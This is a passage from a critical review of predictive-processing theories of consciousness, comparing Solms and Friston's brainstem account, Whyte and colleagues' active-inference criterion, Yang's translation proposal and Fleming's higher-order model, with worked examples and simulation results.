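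The row for influence is harder to reconcile with the rest of the theory. The larger error has a quarter of the influence of the smaller one, because the equation treats a signal with large errors as unreliable. Yet Solms and Friston also say that a large departure from what the body needs increases arousal, and they equate arousal with precision. Someone struggling to breathe should pay more attention to her lack of air. Solms and Friston could reply that the brain keeps many separate precisions, so confidence in the current plan might fall while the precision of the signal from the lungs rises. Solms does say that the brain prioritizes signals from inside the body and cannot override its beliefs about vital needs. But an equation with one error and one precision cannot represent several precisions changing separately.

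### Error, or the adjustment of precision?

Solms is ambiguous about which quantity a person feels. In one place he writes that we feel "the residual prediction error and associated uncertainty", and in another he identifies feeling with the adjustment of precision. He explains the second idea with James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment, in which a demon guards a small door between two chambers of gas and lets only the fast molecules through. The molecules correspond to prediction errors, and Solms says that consciousness is the demon's activity, not the passage of the molecules.

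The difference between feeling the error and feeling the adjustment of precision matters for a toothache that produces a constant error of 2. Once precision has settled at 0.25, the adjustment stops, but the error is still 2. The ache should therefore continue if the sufferer feels the error and fade if she feels the adjustment. Toothaches can last for days, which favours the view that she feels the error. Solms could answer that no real ache is quite constant, since he insists that the body and its surroundings are always changing.

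Errors alone are not enough for consciousness either, because some brain responses to error, such as the mismatch negativity, occur in people who are attending to something else. Precision could explain why those errors go unnoticed, since an error with very low precision has little effect on the rest of the brain. Solms accepts that people usually feel both a selected error and the adjustment that follows. *ActInf GuestStream 16 Mark Solms*, a record of discussions with him in 2022, lists among his claims that perceptual consciousness works by "precision modulation of allostatic prediction errors", where "allostatic" refers to meeting the body's needs by anticipating them. On the most coherent reading, errors provide the content of feeling, and precision determines which errors a person feels.

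### Conscious thought as unfinished prediction

Solms and Friston distinguish three kinds of consciousness. Affective consciousness is raw feeling, such as hunger. Perceptual consciousness arises when feeling extends to something in the world, which Solms expresses as "I feel like this about *that*". Cognitive consciousness is reflection on either of these. In this scheme, the cortex stores representations that are unconscious in themselves and become conscious when arousal selects them.

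Learning to drive a manual car shows how this might work. At first the learner cannot predict what the clutch will do. The car stalls, she gets anxious, and she has to hold each step in mind. According to Solms, the error brings her memory of what she did last time back into working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. The memory becomes unstable there, so she can change it before the brain stores it again. He cites experiments in which fear memories had to be stored again after animals recalled them.

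As a learner driver's predictions improve, she consolidates them in systems below the cortex whose contents are hard to learn, hard to forget and impossible to call up as images. Eventually she changes gear while talking and remembers nothing about it. If the clutch begins to slip, gear changes no longer go as predicted, and she has to think about them again. According to Solms, the task becomes unconscious with practice because working memory holds only about seven items, so the brain uses it sparingly and moves the task elsewhere as soon as possible. Conscious thinking is also useful because it delays action, which gives a person time to try out a move in her head.

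This part of the theory predicts that a content becomes consciously accessible when it bears on an unsolved problem, and stops being accessible once prediction takes over. It also accounts for the listener who finally hears the refrigerator when a visitor asks about noise, since the question creates a problem that listening solves. However, the fading of practised skills from awareness is weak evidence for this account in particular, because a theory that tied access to attention or to demands on working memory would also predict it.

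### Feeling without a cortex

Solms places the source of feeling in the upper part of the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. In his account, a structure there called the periaqueductal grey evaluates the error that remains after each round of action. The arousal system, a scattered group of small nuclei in the same region, then uses chemicals such as noradrenaline and dopamine to change how strongly neurons elsewhere respond to errors, which the theory calls setting the errors' precision.

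His main evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cerebral hemispheres. In 1999 Alan Shewmon and colleagues assessed four of these children in good conditions and judged all four to be conscious. In 2004 the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five families whose affected children were between ten months and five years old. He saw the children smile, laugh and cry at appropriate moments and respond differently to familiar people. They preferred particular toys and tunes, and some had learned to kick hanging trinkets to make a noise. Some also had absence seizures, brief lapses in responsiveness, and their parents could tell when a child was "back". Merker thought these lapses were weighty evidence that the children were conscious the rest of the time, since a child can't lose consciousness without first having it.

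These observations make it hard to believe that the children are unresponsive, as a diagnosis of vegetative state implies. But much of the evidence comes from parents and from a visitor who had joined their support group, and some of the children may have retained a little working cortex. The same behaviour might occur without any experience.

Animal studies avoid some of these problems. *Affect before diagnosis* describes a class in which sixteen students each watched a pair of rats for thirty minutes. One rat had its cortex removed at three days old, and the other had only sham surgery. Twelve students mistook the rat without a cortex for the intact one because it seemed livelier and more curious. Sixteen answers are too few to prove that such rats are livelier, but the students clearly could not spot the missing cortex. Surgery so early in life may have given the rest of the brain time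 to adapt.

*The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* (Solms and Panksepp, 2012) adds evidence from adult patients. The surgeons Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper removed large areas of cortex under local anaesthetic, and the patients remained conscious throughout. Even losing a whole hemisphere had limited effects. But no operation removed the entire cortex, so the remaining cortex might have been enough to sustain consciousness.

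### Small injuries to the brainstem

Damage to a small part of the brainstem can put a person into a coma. Solms has been inconsistent about where the smallest such injury lies. His paper with Friston puts it in the periaqueductal grey, while his 2019 paper puts it in or near the parabrachial nuclei, lower down. Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) are more careful in *When does consciousness arise?* They report that extensive damage to the periaqueductal grey on both sides abolishes nearly all behavioural signs of consciousness in several mammals, while smaller lesions there can leave an animal awake but with a blank stare and no emotional expression. They conclude that the arousal system keeps the brain awake and the periaqueductal grey gives wakefulness its feeling. However, an animal that no longer expresses emotion may still feel it.

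Experiments with anaesthetics give the cleanest evidence. Baron and Devor (2023), in *From molecule to oblivion*, report that minute amounts of certain anaesthetics quickly made animals unconscious when injected into one small area of the brainstem, but not when injected elsewhere. Destroying that area made animals relatively insensitive to the same drugs when they were given to the whole body. The drugs are therefore unlikely to work only by quietening the entire cortex.

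Marshall Devor and Mark Baron went further in a 2026 paper in *The Neuroscientist*, arguing that the brainstem computes "raw sentience", the bare sense of being a conscious self (Dolan, 2026, *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*). Part of their argument is that stimulating the cortex can make people see flashes or hear sounds but rarely causes pain, even in areas that normally respond to pain. *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness* (Starr, 2026) adds that pain, unlike sight or hearing, has no single dedicated area in the cortex. If so, stimulation might rarely cause pain because pain arises in the brainstem, or because pain requires a pattern of activity across many cortical areas that an electrode in one place cannot produce.

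Most researchers agree that consciousness depends on the brainstem but think the brainstem only keeps the cortex running. RNZ (2025) compares it to a television's power supply, which is needed for a picture but does not determine what the picture shows. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls the brainstem theory a minority view but accepts that the evidence does not rule it out.

Solms replies that the brainstem affects what people feel as well as how awake they are. Many drugs for depression and psychosis act on the chemicals that its nuclei supply. Patients can also report powerful feelings when these deep structures are stimulated, and in one published case stimulation during surgery brought on severe depression. This evidence counts against the comparison with a power supply, but those patients had a cortex, and their feelings may have depended on it. That is hard to test, because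 children who lack a cortex cannot say what they feel.

Solms also claims that the evidence shows a double dissociation, the standard test in neuropsychology for whether two functions are separate. That would require one injury that removed raw feeling and spared conscious perception, and another that did the opposite. But he describes a one-way dependence: the cortex needs the brainstem, but not vice versa.

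The brainstem's age, which popular accounts often emphasise, adds little to the case for this view. SelfAwarePatterns' *Mark Solms' theory of consciousness* (2021) points out that the forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain all appeared very early in vertebrate evolution, and that fish have a forerunner of the cortex.

Even conclusive evidence that feeling arises in the brainstem would not show that feeling is uncertainty. None of these studies measured prediction error or precision. A theorist could accept all of them and still hold that the brainstem detects needs without estimating how reliable its signals are. In their abstract, Sal-Sarria and colleagues argue from anatomy, arousal and development without mentioning uncertainty or precision. A better test would keep the need constant and vary how predictable its satisfaction is. For example, two groups of people might be equally thirsty, but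 only one would know when water was coming. Solms's theory implies that the group that doesn't know should feel worse. Even then, the result would concern what makes thirst unpleasant, and thirst might be conscious for some other reason.

### Familiar scenes

If people are conscious only of what they have failed to predict, it is hard to see why familiar surroundings do not fade from view. A woman sitting in her own kitchen can see the table, the cups and the window, and could describe any of them on request, even though nothing surprises her and she has no problem to solve.

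Solms and Friston accept that the woman's conscious perception of the kitchen should fade if nothing changed. They call conscious perception of the outside world "predictive work-in-progress" and say it wanes in monotonous conditions, citing a 1953 experiment by Lorrin Riggs and colleagues in which objects disappeared when people's gaze stayed fixed on them. In ordinary life the eyes move several times a second, so she keeps getting new input from the kitchen. Her brain can therefore have errors to resolve even when she doesn't feel surprised.

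This reply faces two objections. Steadily viewed objects might disappear because cells in the eye respond less and less to constant light, which would have little to do with solving problems. And if the small errors caused by eye movements are enough to keep the cups in awareness, it is unclear why similar small errors in the sound of a refrigerator are not enough to make someone hear it. To explain the difference, Solms would have to appeal to attention, which he identifies with the precision of signals from outside the body. The amount of uncertainty would then no longer determine what a person is conscious of.

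Solms and Friston also come close to the opposite view at one point. They discuss a finding that paying attention to a pattern shortens its afterimage, while consciously seeing the pattern lengthens it. They propose that attention raises precision at low levels of the hierarchy, while seeing normally goes with confident beliefs at higher levels. A best-guess theorist could say the same about seeing. Experiments that compare how readily expected and unexpected things reach awareness test the two views more directly.

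### Uncertainty that nobody feels

The brain handles a lot of uncertainty unconsciously. Someone who talks to a friend while crossing uneven cobblestones corrects her balance at every step, and she usually could not say how. Solms would answer that automatic responses handle these errors, so they require a choice only if she trips.

This is reasonable, but it changes the theory. Solms and Friston hold that every group of neurons that signals errors has its own precision, which the brain keeps adjusting. If adjusting precision were enough for consciousness, the woman should feel the corrections to her balance too. They avoid this conclusion by denying that every system with these dynamics has feelings. In the 2019 paper, Solms says that feeling becomes necessary only when an organism has to compare several kinds of need in new and changing situations. Feeling therefore depends largely on competing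 needs and the demand to choose between them, and uncertainty matters because it makes the choice difficult. Solms and Friston concede that evolution might have done the same job with unfelt signals.

### Access by extension

Much of the evidence for the theory concerns phenomenal consciousness. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes a little-noticed argument by Smith, who concluded that children with hydranencephaly have experiences but lack access consciousness in the normal sense. Smith allowed that they might have another, emotional kind of access, which would explain how they tell their main carer from strangers. Devor and Baron also distinguish the raw sentience that interests them from awareness of particular sights, sounds and memories.

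*Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) comes close to Solms's view by treating "basic arousal" as a fundamental kind of consciousness that does not need the cortex. Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull define consciousness as the capacity to feel. They suggest that a primitive form of it may begin in the last three months of pregnancy, when the brainstem is fairly mature and the cortex is not. They do not see the late insulation of nerve fibres in the cortex as a problem, because they think the brainstem's feeling system uses mainly fibres with little or no insulation.

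Their proposal fits poorly with the earlier account of what feeling is for. A fetus has few choices to make, and its mother's body meets most of its needs. If it feels anything, feeling must begin before the animal can use it to choose between actions, and Solms would need to explain why. He could say that the mechanism matures before the animal needs it, as the lungs do.

Solms and his co-authors grant in the same paper that experimental work on perceptual awareness agrees with the leading cortical theories. Since perceptual awareness includes most of what people can report, they leave the best-studied cases of conscious access largely to the cortex. Solms can still explain access by saying that arousal from the brainstem selects what the cortex makes available, but a similar selection could take place within the cortex. The claim that a content becomes conscious when someone needs it to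 make a choice does not depend on his being right about the brainstem.

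## The view that access depends on beliefs able to guide a choice

The neuroscientist Christopher Whyte and a group that includes Jakob Hohwy, Ryan Smith, Karl Friston and Anil Seth also tie awareness to choice, but they don't base awareness on feeling. In 2014 Hohwy had suggested only that the brain's selection of conscious contents had something to do with action. The group now bases a more definite answer on computer models that use active inference to simulate well-known experiments on awareness. In all the models, the beliefs that best match what people report can guide choices about what to do. Whyte and colleagues therefore propose that a posterior belief is conscious if it is precise enough, and lasts long enough, to inform a choice between distinct options.

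### How the models choose

Since the results of a policy are not yet known, the models score it by its expected free energy, *G*, and favour policies with a low score:

*G*(*π*) = risk + ambiguity − novelty

risk = divergence between *q*(*o* | *π*) and *p*(*o* | *C*)

ambiguity = average of H[*p*(*o* | *s*)] under *q*(*s* | *π*)

novelty = average divergence between *q*(*A* | *o*, *s*, *π*) and *q*(*A*)

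Here *π* is the policy, *C* stands for the agent's preferences, *A* for its beliefs about which causes produce which observations, and H for entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Risk is the distance between what the agent expects to observe under the policy and what it prefers to observe, such as a normal body temperature. Ambiguity is high when the observations would reveal little about their causes, and switching on the light in a dark room lowers it. Novelty is the amount the agent expects to learn about *A*. The agent favours policies with more novelty, so someone with a new refrigerator might leave the door open to learn what the alarm sounds like.

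Suppose the hum has stopped and the listener thinks her refrigerator is equally likely to be broken or between cycles. She can keep listening from her desk, which gives a clue that is right 60 percent of the time, or get up and feel inside, which gives one that is right 95 percent of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that she has no preference about what she finds and nothing to learn about how reliable the clues are. The formula represents preferences as probabilities, so someone who doesn't mind getting up assigns 0.5 each to sitting and standing, while someone who would rather stay put might assign 0.7 to sitting and 0.3 to standing.

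| | Listen from the desk | Feel inside |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Risk, if she doesn't mind getting up | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Expected free energy | 1.37 | 0.89 |
| Risk, if she would rather stay seated | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Expected free energy | 1.03 | 1.40 |

The model turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to e^(−*G*). The probability of getting up is therefore 0.62 with no preference about sitting, and 0.41 with a preference for sitting. Her belief about the refrigerator can also inform the choice, in the sense that if she were already certain the refrigerator was fine, feeling inside would lose its advantage because no clue could change her mind.

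### Precise enough, for long enough

The theory assumes that lower levels of the brain's hierarchy estimate continuous quantities, such as the brightness of a patch or the speed of an edge, while higher levels represent distinct alternatives, such as whether a shape is a square. Continuous estimates are good enough for reflexes and balance. But a person who says "I see a square" has to choose between that report and saying that she sees none, and only one of the two can be true. Whyte and colleagues infer that access occurs where the brain converts continuous estimates into distinct alternatives. They don't place it at the top of the hierarchy, because beliefs there change too slowly to match what people perceive from moment to moment.

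Duration matters because input from the eyes changes several times a second, and a belief that changed with it would not last long enough to use in planning. Precision also matters, since a belief that assigns a probability of 0.52 to a square being present and 0.48 to its being absent is little help in deciding what to say.

Whyte and colleagues insist that a belief is conscious because it can inform a choice, whether or not the person uses it. This helps with a case that troubled Solms. The woman in her familiar kitchen can be aware of the cups because her belief about them is steady and precise and would guide her hand if she wanted one.

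Whyte and colleagues say that the precision a belief needs depends on the task and the kind of decision, so there is no fixed threshold. In fog, a driver may be sure enough that something is on the road to brake for it, but not nearly sure enough to call it a deer.

This flexibility causes a problem with blindsight, because the patient's forced guesses are also choices. If any choice counts, the theory implies that he has access to the line in his blind area, but on Block's definition he does not. Whyte and colleagues can answer that only choices about what to report seeing are relevant, and that his belief is too weak to support "I see a line". They seem to intend this, since they give special weight to subjective reports. But then we have to decide which choices reveal awareness before we can apply the criterion.

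### A simulated observer

Much of the theory comes from a model in Whyte and Smith's *The Predictive Global Neuronal Workspace* (2020). Their simulated observer looks at a pattern of short bars surrounded by coloured discs. Midway through a trial, a square may replace the bars, which then return. At the end, the observer either states whether it saw a square or makes a forced choice between two options.

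The model's lower level represents the visual system. It holds beliefs about the inner pattern, the colour of the discs, the focus of attention and the word the observer is producing. The upper level represents a network of frontal and parietal areas. It holds beliefs about the whole sequence (bars throughout, or bars interrupted by a square), the stage the trial has reached and the kind of report to give. The upper level receives the lower level's conclusions as observations and sends predictions back down. The model needs more than one level because a sentence such as "I see a square" takes longer than any of its words and longer than the square is on the screen, so some part of the system has to keep track of the whole sentence and the reason for producing it.

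The model represents both signal strength and attention as precision, which is how sharply the probability of an input differs between the patterns that could have produced it. To take invented numbers, if an input has a probability of 0.9 given a square and 0.1 given bars, an observer who initially considered the two equally likely becomes 90 percent confident in the square. A brief display or a lack of attention flattens the probabilities, perhaps to 0.55 and 0.45, and the same observer becomes only 55 percent confident.

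Whyte and Smith ran 100 trials with a square in each of four conditions:

| Signal | Attention to the square | Correct forced choices | Reports of seeing the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | 47% | 10% |
| Strong | No | 58% | 11% |
| Weak | Yes | 61% | 36% |
| Strong | Yes | 96% | 99% |

This resembles a pattern that Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues described in 2006. People reliably report a stimulus only if it is strong and they attend to it, though a stimulus that meets only one of these conditions can still influence what they do.

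The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. Whyte and Smith acknowledge that they searched for settings that would reproduce the published findings. They correctly argue that the search could have failed, but the settings were flexible. The two "weak" conditions used different signal values, and the two "unattended" conditions used different attention values. They also gave forced choices a lower threshold than reports because people often guess correctly about things they deny seeing. They therefore partly assumed the gap between guessing and reporting, which is the feature of the data that most needs explaining. Also, pure guessing would produce at least 58 correct answers in 100 about one time in fifteen.

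### When the late wave appears

The model does better at explaining late brain waves like the P3b, which it was not obviously built to explain. It treats scalp voltage as reflecting how fast activity changes in the neurons that carry a belief. A late wave should therefore appear when beliefs at the upper level change quickly. If the belief in a square rises gradually, or was high to begin with, the observer can report the square without producing a wave.

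Michael Pitts and colleagues had found such a separation. In their experiment, people watched the discs for a change of colour while the bars inside turned into a square for 300 milliseconds at a time. Afterwards, half of the participants said they had not noticed any square. The question alerted the participants, and all of them noticed the square when they repeated the task, but their EEG still showed no late wave. The wave appeared in a final stage, when the participants had to attend to the inner pattern.

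Whyte and Smith set the simulated signal strength so that the observer missed the square about half the time, then varied only attention. With very little attention, the observer reported the square in 53 percent of trials. With slightly more, it reported the square in 99 percent, but the upper-level belief rose too gradually to produce a late wave. With full attention, it reported the square every time, and a large late wave appeared.

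The simulation does not fully match the experiment, because half of the people in the experiment missed the square throughout the first stage, whereas the one simulated observer missed it in about half of the trials. If trials were independent, such an observer would have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing ten squares in a row, so it would almost certainly have detected the square before being asked about it. Real inattention seems to be more persistent. The explanation of the wave does not depend on this detail, though, and it makes testable predictions, such as a smaller wave when people expect the stimulus.

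Whyte and Smith also say that the model could explain why rewards affect what people see, which was a problem for the best-guess account of rivalry. In the model, the observer chooses its report by expected free energy, which depends partly on its preferences. However, a person paid to say "square" might say it more often without seeing more squares. A preference that affects the choice of report explains the report, but explaining a change in perception would take a further step.

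### Holding something in mind as an action

People in a no-report design may see a stimulus with no reason to remember it. Whyte, Hohwy and Smith (2022), in *An active inference model of conscious access*, extended the earlier model by treating the use of working memory as a mental action, which the observer chooses in the same way as an eye movement. The model's policies control how precisely the lower level's conclusions pass into the upper level, and how firmly the upper level holds them afterwards.

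They simulated a masking experiment with and without report. When the observer had to report, it chose to admit the stimulus to working memory and keep it there. Upper-level activity was high for stimuli it reported seeing, and a large late wave appeared. When no report was necessary, the observer had no reason to hold on to the stimulus, so upper-level activity fell and the late wave disappeared.

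The modellers then had to show that the second observer, which made no report, still had access to the stimulus. They ran the reporting version with stimuli of many strengths and recorded how often each degree of upper-level confidence led to a report of seeing. The second observer's confidence was well above the point at which the reporting version would report seeing the stimulus on nearly every trial.

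This procedure gives "capacity" a definite meaning, because the modeller keeps the belief as it is and asks what would have happened if the observer had needed it. In the refrigerator example, if the test allowed the listener to turn her attention to the hum before answering, the hum would have been accessible all along, since she lacked only attention. If her belief has to stay as it is, she probably did not have access to the hum, because her upper levels carried only a vague belief about it. A visitor's question could make the belief precise by getting her to listen. The end of the hum could also make it precise, by producing an error too large for an inattentive upper level to ignore. In a related model that Whyte and colleagues describe, a distracted agent notices its own distraction only when an unexpected tone arrives.

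The scale itself is harder to justify. It comes from an observer with a reporting task, and on the group's own theory the threshold changes with the task. Someone gazing idly out of a window has no task, so it isn't clear which scale we should use to decide whether she has access to the tree outside. The modellers could say that a content is accessible if it would support an ordinary report such as "there's a tree". That is sensible, but it would make the theory less flexible than they claim.

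### Comparison with the global workspace

Whyte and Smith present their model as a version of global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it is available to many specialised processes in the brain at once. Dehaene and colleagues later identified the workspace with long-range connections between prefrontal and parietal cortex. On their account, a stimulus becomes conscious when it sets off ignition, a late, sudden surge of activity in this network.

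Two sets of findings challenged the theory. First, the late wave was absent in people who plainly saw the square. Second, researchers could work out the position or orientation of a stimulus from brain activity even when the participant had not seen it, in some cases from activity in frontal and parietal areas. If information can be in the workspace without being conscious, reaching the workspace cannot be enough to make it conscious.

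The predictive version handles both. In the simulation, an unattended square raises upper-level activity slightly, and a sensitive enough analysis would detect this. The observer still doesn't report the square, because its belief in the square is not far enough ahead of its belief in the bars. Access therefore depends on whether the resulting belief is decisive, whereas in the original theory it depends on whether information has reached the network. Whyte and Smith complain that workspace theorists stopped calling the late wave a marker of consciousness without offering a new prediction in its place. Their own model has the advantage of predicting when the wave should appear.

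The choice of which network matters still comes from workspace theory, as does the idea that access consists in wide availability. Safron (2020), in *An Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) of Consciousness*, makes a similar combination and likewise suggests that access requires a system to model actions it might take. But he disagrees about the brain areas involved, because he thinks experience itself arises mainly towards the back of the cortex.

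### Why people see cups

If access requires a belief that can guide a choice, this might also explain which level of the hierarchy people are aware of. Early stages of vision estimate exactly where brightness changes most sharply, but people are aware of edges, colours, shapes and cups, not of these estimates as such. The philosophers Francesco Marchi and Jakob Hohwy argue that consciousness has this intermediate scope because the middle levels represent things a creature can act on. A person can reach for a cup or describe its colour, but she has no use for a map of brightness changes. What counts as useful depends on her body and on what she has learned, so a trained musician might be aware of an interval that others hear only as part of a tune.

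One objection is that people are aware of many things they can do nothing about, such as a distant galaxy seen through a telescope. The reply is that attending, remembering and reporting are also actions. But if reporting counts, people can act on anything they can report, and the explanation comes close to restating the definition of access. It would still explain something if precision and duration predicted which contents people can report, since neither is part of the definition.

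The simulations do not test this idea. They model the entire visual system as one level, so the observer cannot be aware of a shape's colour without also being aware of its identity, as people sometimes can be. Whyte and Smith acknowledge this and suggest letting shallower and deeper levels of vision update the upper level separately.

### Access as translation into symbols

In *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, Tianming Yang (2026) draws the boundary in nearly the same place but for a different reason. Yang argues that the brain works in two formats. "System C" is continuous. It runs perception and movement in many parallel streams, and each state shades gradually into its neighbours. "System D" uses discrete symbols and handles roughly one operation at a time. Its symbols stay the same whatever the size or intensity of the stimulus and whichever sense detects it.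 For example, some neurons deep in the temporal lobe respond to photographs of one particular person, her written name and her spoken name, but not to other people.

The two systems make different mistakes. When adding 3.2 and 4.9, System C gives an approximate magnitude that may be slightly too high or too low, and its errors grow as the numbers do. System D gives 8.1 or makes a recognisable slip, such as getting 7.1 by not carrying the one.

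Yang proposes that conscious access requires translation between these formats. A whole region of similar continuous states maps onto one symbol, and a looser mapping in reverse turns the symbol back into continuous activity, which is how he explains mental imagery. Accessed content exists in both formats at once. He predicts that when someone becomes aware of a stimulus, brain recordings should show responses to different members of a category becoming more alike in the areas that carry symbols, while responses to different categories remain distinct. On trials where the person misses the same stimulus, this change should be weak or absent. The change should also lag behind the continuous response by an interval that practice can shorten but not remove.

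He accepts that System C works by prediction but denies that this explains access. A more precise continuous signal improves the input to the translation, but in his view even a very precise signal can't be reported until the brain has translated it. This is a good objection to any theory that equates awareness with the best guess or with high precision alone. It is much weaker against Whyte and colleagues, who already require distinct alternatives and place access at the point of conversion.

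Whyte's group and Yang disagree about how much a discrete belief has to do. Whyte's group requires only that it separate options, such as "square" and "no square". Yang requires an abstract symbol that can combine with others according to rules. Suppose an animal learns to sort moving patterns into two groups, using neurons whose categories remain tied to vision. Its belief about the group can guide a choice, so it meets the first standard. It fails Yang's because he explicitly distinguishes such categories from symbols.

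Fine differences in perception seem to favour the less demanding standard. A person choosing paint can see that one green is slightly yellower than another, though she has no name for either, and she can use the difference as a reason to buy one of them. She seems to have access to detail that a single symbol for green would discard. Yang could reply that she keeps a continuous representation of each colour alongside the symbol. But if the continuous detail can serve as her reason, the symbol alone does not explain her access. Whyte's group can say more simply that she is choosing between "yellower" and "not yellower".

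Yang makes more specific predictions about the brain. He expects the change of format to appear earlier and more clearly in the temporal lobe than in the frontal and parietal network that the simulations emphasise. His paper contains no new data, and preparing a report could confound its proposed comparison between reported and missed stimuli. A person who is about to answer "face" or "house" has to categorise what she saw, so her brain responses might become more categorical because she is preparing the answer. A no-report design would help to separate the effects of access from those of preparing an answer.

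### Does the criterion follow from minimising free energy?

Whyte and colleagues base their theory on three core commitments. The first is that brains minimise variational and expected free energy in everything they do, consciously or not. The second is that conscious contents correspond to inferred states of the world, body or brain, so contents cannot change unless a posterior belief does. The third is that a belief is conscious if it can inform a choice in the way described above. They say the formalism in some sense entails the first two, and they call the third an "inference to the best explanation" from the models that fit the experiments.

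Whyte and colleagues are right not to claim that their criterion follows from minimising free energy. If it did, it would apply to anything that minimises free energy with the right sort of model, including the simulated observer, which has precise and lasting beliefs that guide its reports. They call the criterion necessary and sufficient only for humans and for animals with similar brains, and remain agnostic about very different systems. Even the second commitment seems to need an extra assumption, because the mathematics describes how beliefs change, not what anyone is conscious of.

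An inference to the best explanation depends on which cases need explaining. Almost all the experiments behind these models use a report or some other choice to detect awareness, so it would be surprising if the beliefs that matched awareness in them did not guide reports and choices. The 2022 model goes somewhat further, identifying access where nobody reports anything, but with a scale taken from reports.

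*Active inference as a computational framework for consciousness* also holds that proposals of this kind need refinement before they amount to a theory of the underlying process. Other critics think the framework is flexible enough to accommodate almost any result. The group does make some predictions that could fail. One is that people should become aware of a change sooner when they actively sample the stimulus, and *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* sets out a plan to test it. That experiment would tell us more about attention and eye movements than about the criterion itself. Experimenters could more easily isolate the criterion's requirement that a belief last for some time by comparing stimuli that people discriminate equally well but whose traces in the brain last for different lengths of time. If people reported the stimuli with shorter-lived traces just as often,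 and could reason from them just as well, a belief would not need to last to be conscious.

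## The view that access depends on a model of one's own confidence

Whyte's group requires only that a belief be precise enough to guide a choice. A brain could meet that requirement without estimating whether it was seeing well, or seeing anything at all. Other theorists think this further estimate makes a content accessible, so that awareness depends on the brain modelling the reliability of its own states as well as the world.

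The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming gives the clearest version of this view in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (2020). He asks what a brain has to work out before a person can say "I am aware of an apple", and leaves aside whether people have experiences they cannot report.

### Judging that something is there

The higher-order state space model adds one level to the usual hierarchy of predictions and errors. The lower level holds beliefs about contents, such as whether the object in view is an apple or an orange. The upper level has a single variable that runs from "absent" to "present". It carries no information about what is there, so the same variable applies to apples, words and faces. Fleming identifies awareness with the state of this upper level.

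To judge presence, the brain adds up the support that the sensory signal *x* gives to every possible content *w*:

*P*(present | *x*) ∝ *P*(present) × Σ *P*(*w* | present) × *P*(*x* | *w*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The same calculation for "absent" has only one possible content, "nothing", and comparing the two results gives the actual probability.

Suppose that after a quick glimpse, "nothing" has a probability of 0.30, and an apple, an orange, a pear and a plum have 0.175 each. "Nothing" is the most probable single content, so a simple version of the best-guess view implies that the viewer will see nothing. But the fruits' probabilities add up to 0.70, so in Fleming's model she will say that she saw something but couldn't tell what it was, as people sometimes do. A best-guess theorist could reply that "some object or other" is also a hypothesis, and the most probable one,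 but this comes close to adding Fleming's upper level under another name.

The model also allows people to guess well without awareness, much as the best-guess view does. The lower level can favour one tilt of a line over the other while the upper level infers that nothing is there.

Blindsight patients whose guesses are nearly always correct are a problem for this model, as they are for the best-guess view. To explain these cases, Fleming suggests that inactivating the upper level could stop people from reporting that they see anything while the lower level still distinguishes left from right. He adds that a single lesion might have no effect, since other regions could do the same job. This redundancy is plausible, but it makes the prediction hard to refute.

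### Why seeing something changes more than seeing nothing

Seeing an apple differs from seeing an orange, but failing to see an apple is much like failing to see an orange. "Present" therefore covers far more contents than "absent" does. A viewer who concludes that there is an apple has to revise her beliefs more than one who concludes that there is nothing.

The table gives invented cases in which four fruits are equally likely at first and the viewer ends up certain about what is there. The size of the revision is the divergence between her old and new beliefs, which is the same quantity as the complexity term in free energy.

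| | She sees an apple | She sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A fruit appears half the time: revision of contents | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| A fruit appears half the time: revision of presence | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A fruit appears 95% of the time: revision of contents | 1.44 | 3.00 |
| A fruit appears 95% of the time: revision of presence | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Fleming treats the size of the revision as a rough proxy for brain activity. He simulated a masking experiment in which the signal became more precise as the mask came later. As precision increased, the difference in revision size between "seen" and "unseen" trials grew at the level of contents, while revisions at the upper level stayed about equal. He proposes that the difference at the lower level is the ignition that workspace theorists observe. On his account, the brain's response is larger when people see the stimulus because they have more to revise,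 and broadcasting is not needed to explain it.

The lower half of the table suggests a test of this. If a target nearly always appeared, its absence should produce the larger response, and it isn't obvious why a workspace would ignite for a stimulus that never came. The refrigerator is a natural example, since the listener's brain predicts that the hum will continue and the silence violates that prediction.

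The theories also differ about ordinary trials in which people report seeing nothing. As Fleming reads workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex should stay quiet on these trials, whereas his own model implies that it must reach a decision. He cites an experiment by Merten and Nieder, who trained monkeys to report whether a faint shape had appeared. A later cue indicated which movement to make, so the decision was separated from preparing a response. Some prefrontal neurons tracked "seen" decisions and others tracked "unseen" ones, with similar strength and timing.

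### Knowing when one's senses are unreliable

Someone who listens for the refrigerator and finds the kitchen silent is aware of an absence. Someone absorbed in her work may be aware of neither the hum nor the silence. Fleming and a co-author argue that researchers should look for different brain states in these two cases. The simplest form of the model has no obvious way to represent the second case, because its upper level runs only from "absent" to "present".

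An extension of the model would help with the case of the absorbed listener. Fleming imagines someone in a dark room who hears a sound indicating that there may have been a faint flash. He supposes that the activity in her early visual areas is the same whether her eyes are open or closed. With her eyes closed, she can be sure that she didn't see a flash, because bodily sensations lead her not to expect reliable visual signals. In the extended model, the upper level would represent both whether she could perceive something and whether she does. For the absorbed listener, it might assign a low probability to her being able to hear a faint noise.

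### Looking for a shared signal of presence

If the model is right, the brain should carry a signal of presence that is the same whatever the person sees. Dijkstra, Warrington and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Structure for Perceptual Awareness in the Human Brain*, tested whether expectations about presence and about content have separate effects. Before each trial, participants saw a coloured shape. The shape indicated how likely a picture was to follow, and the colour indicated whether a picture would more likely be a face or a house. A yellow circle, for example, meant that only visual noise would probably follow, but that any picture would probably be a house.

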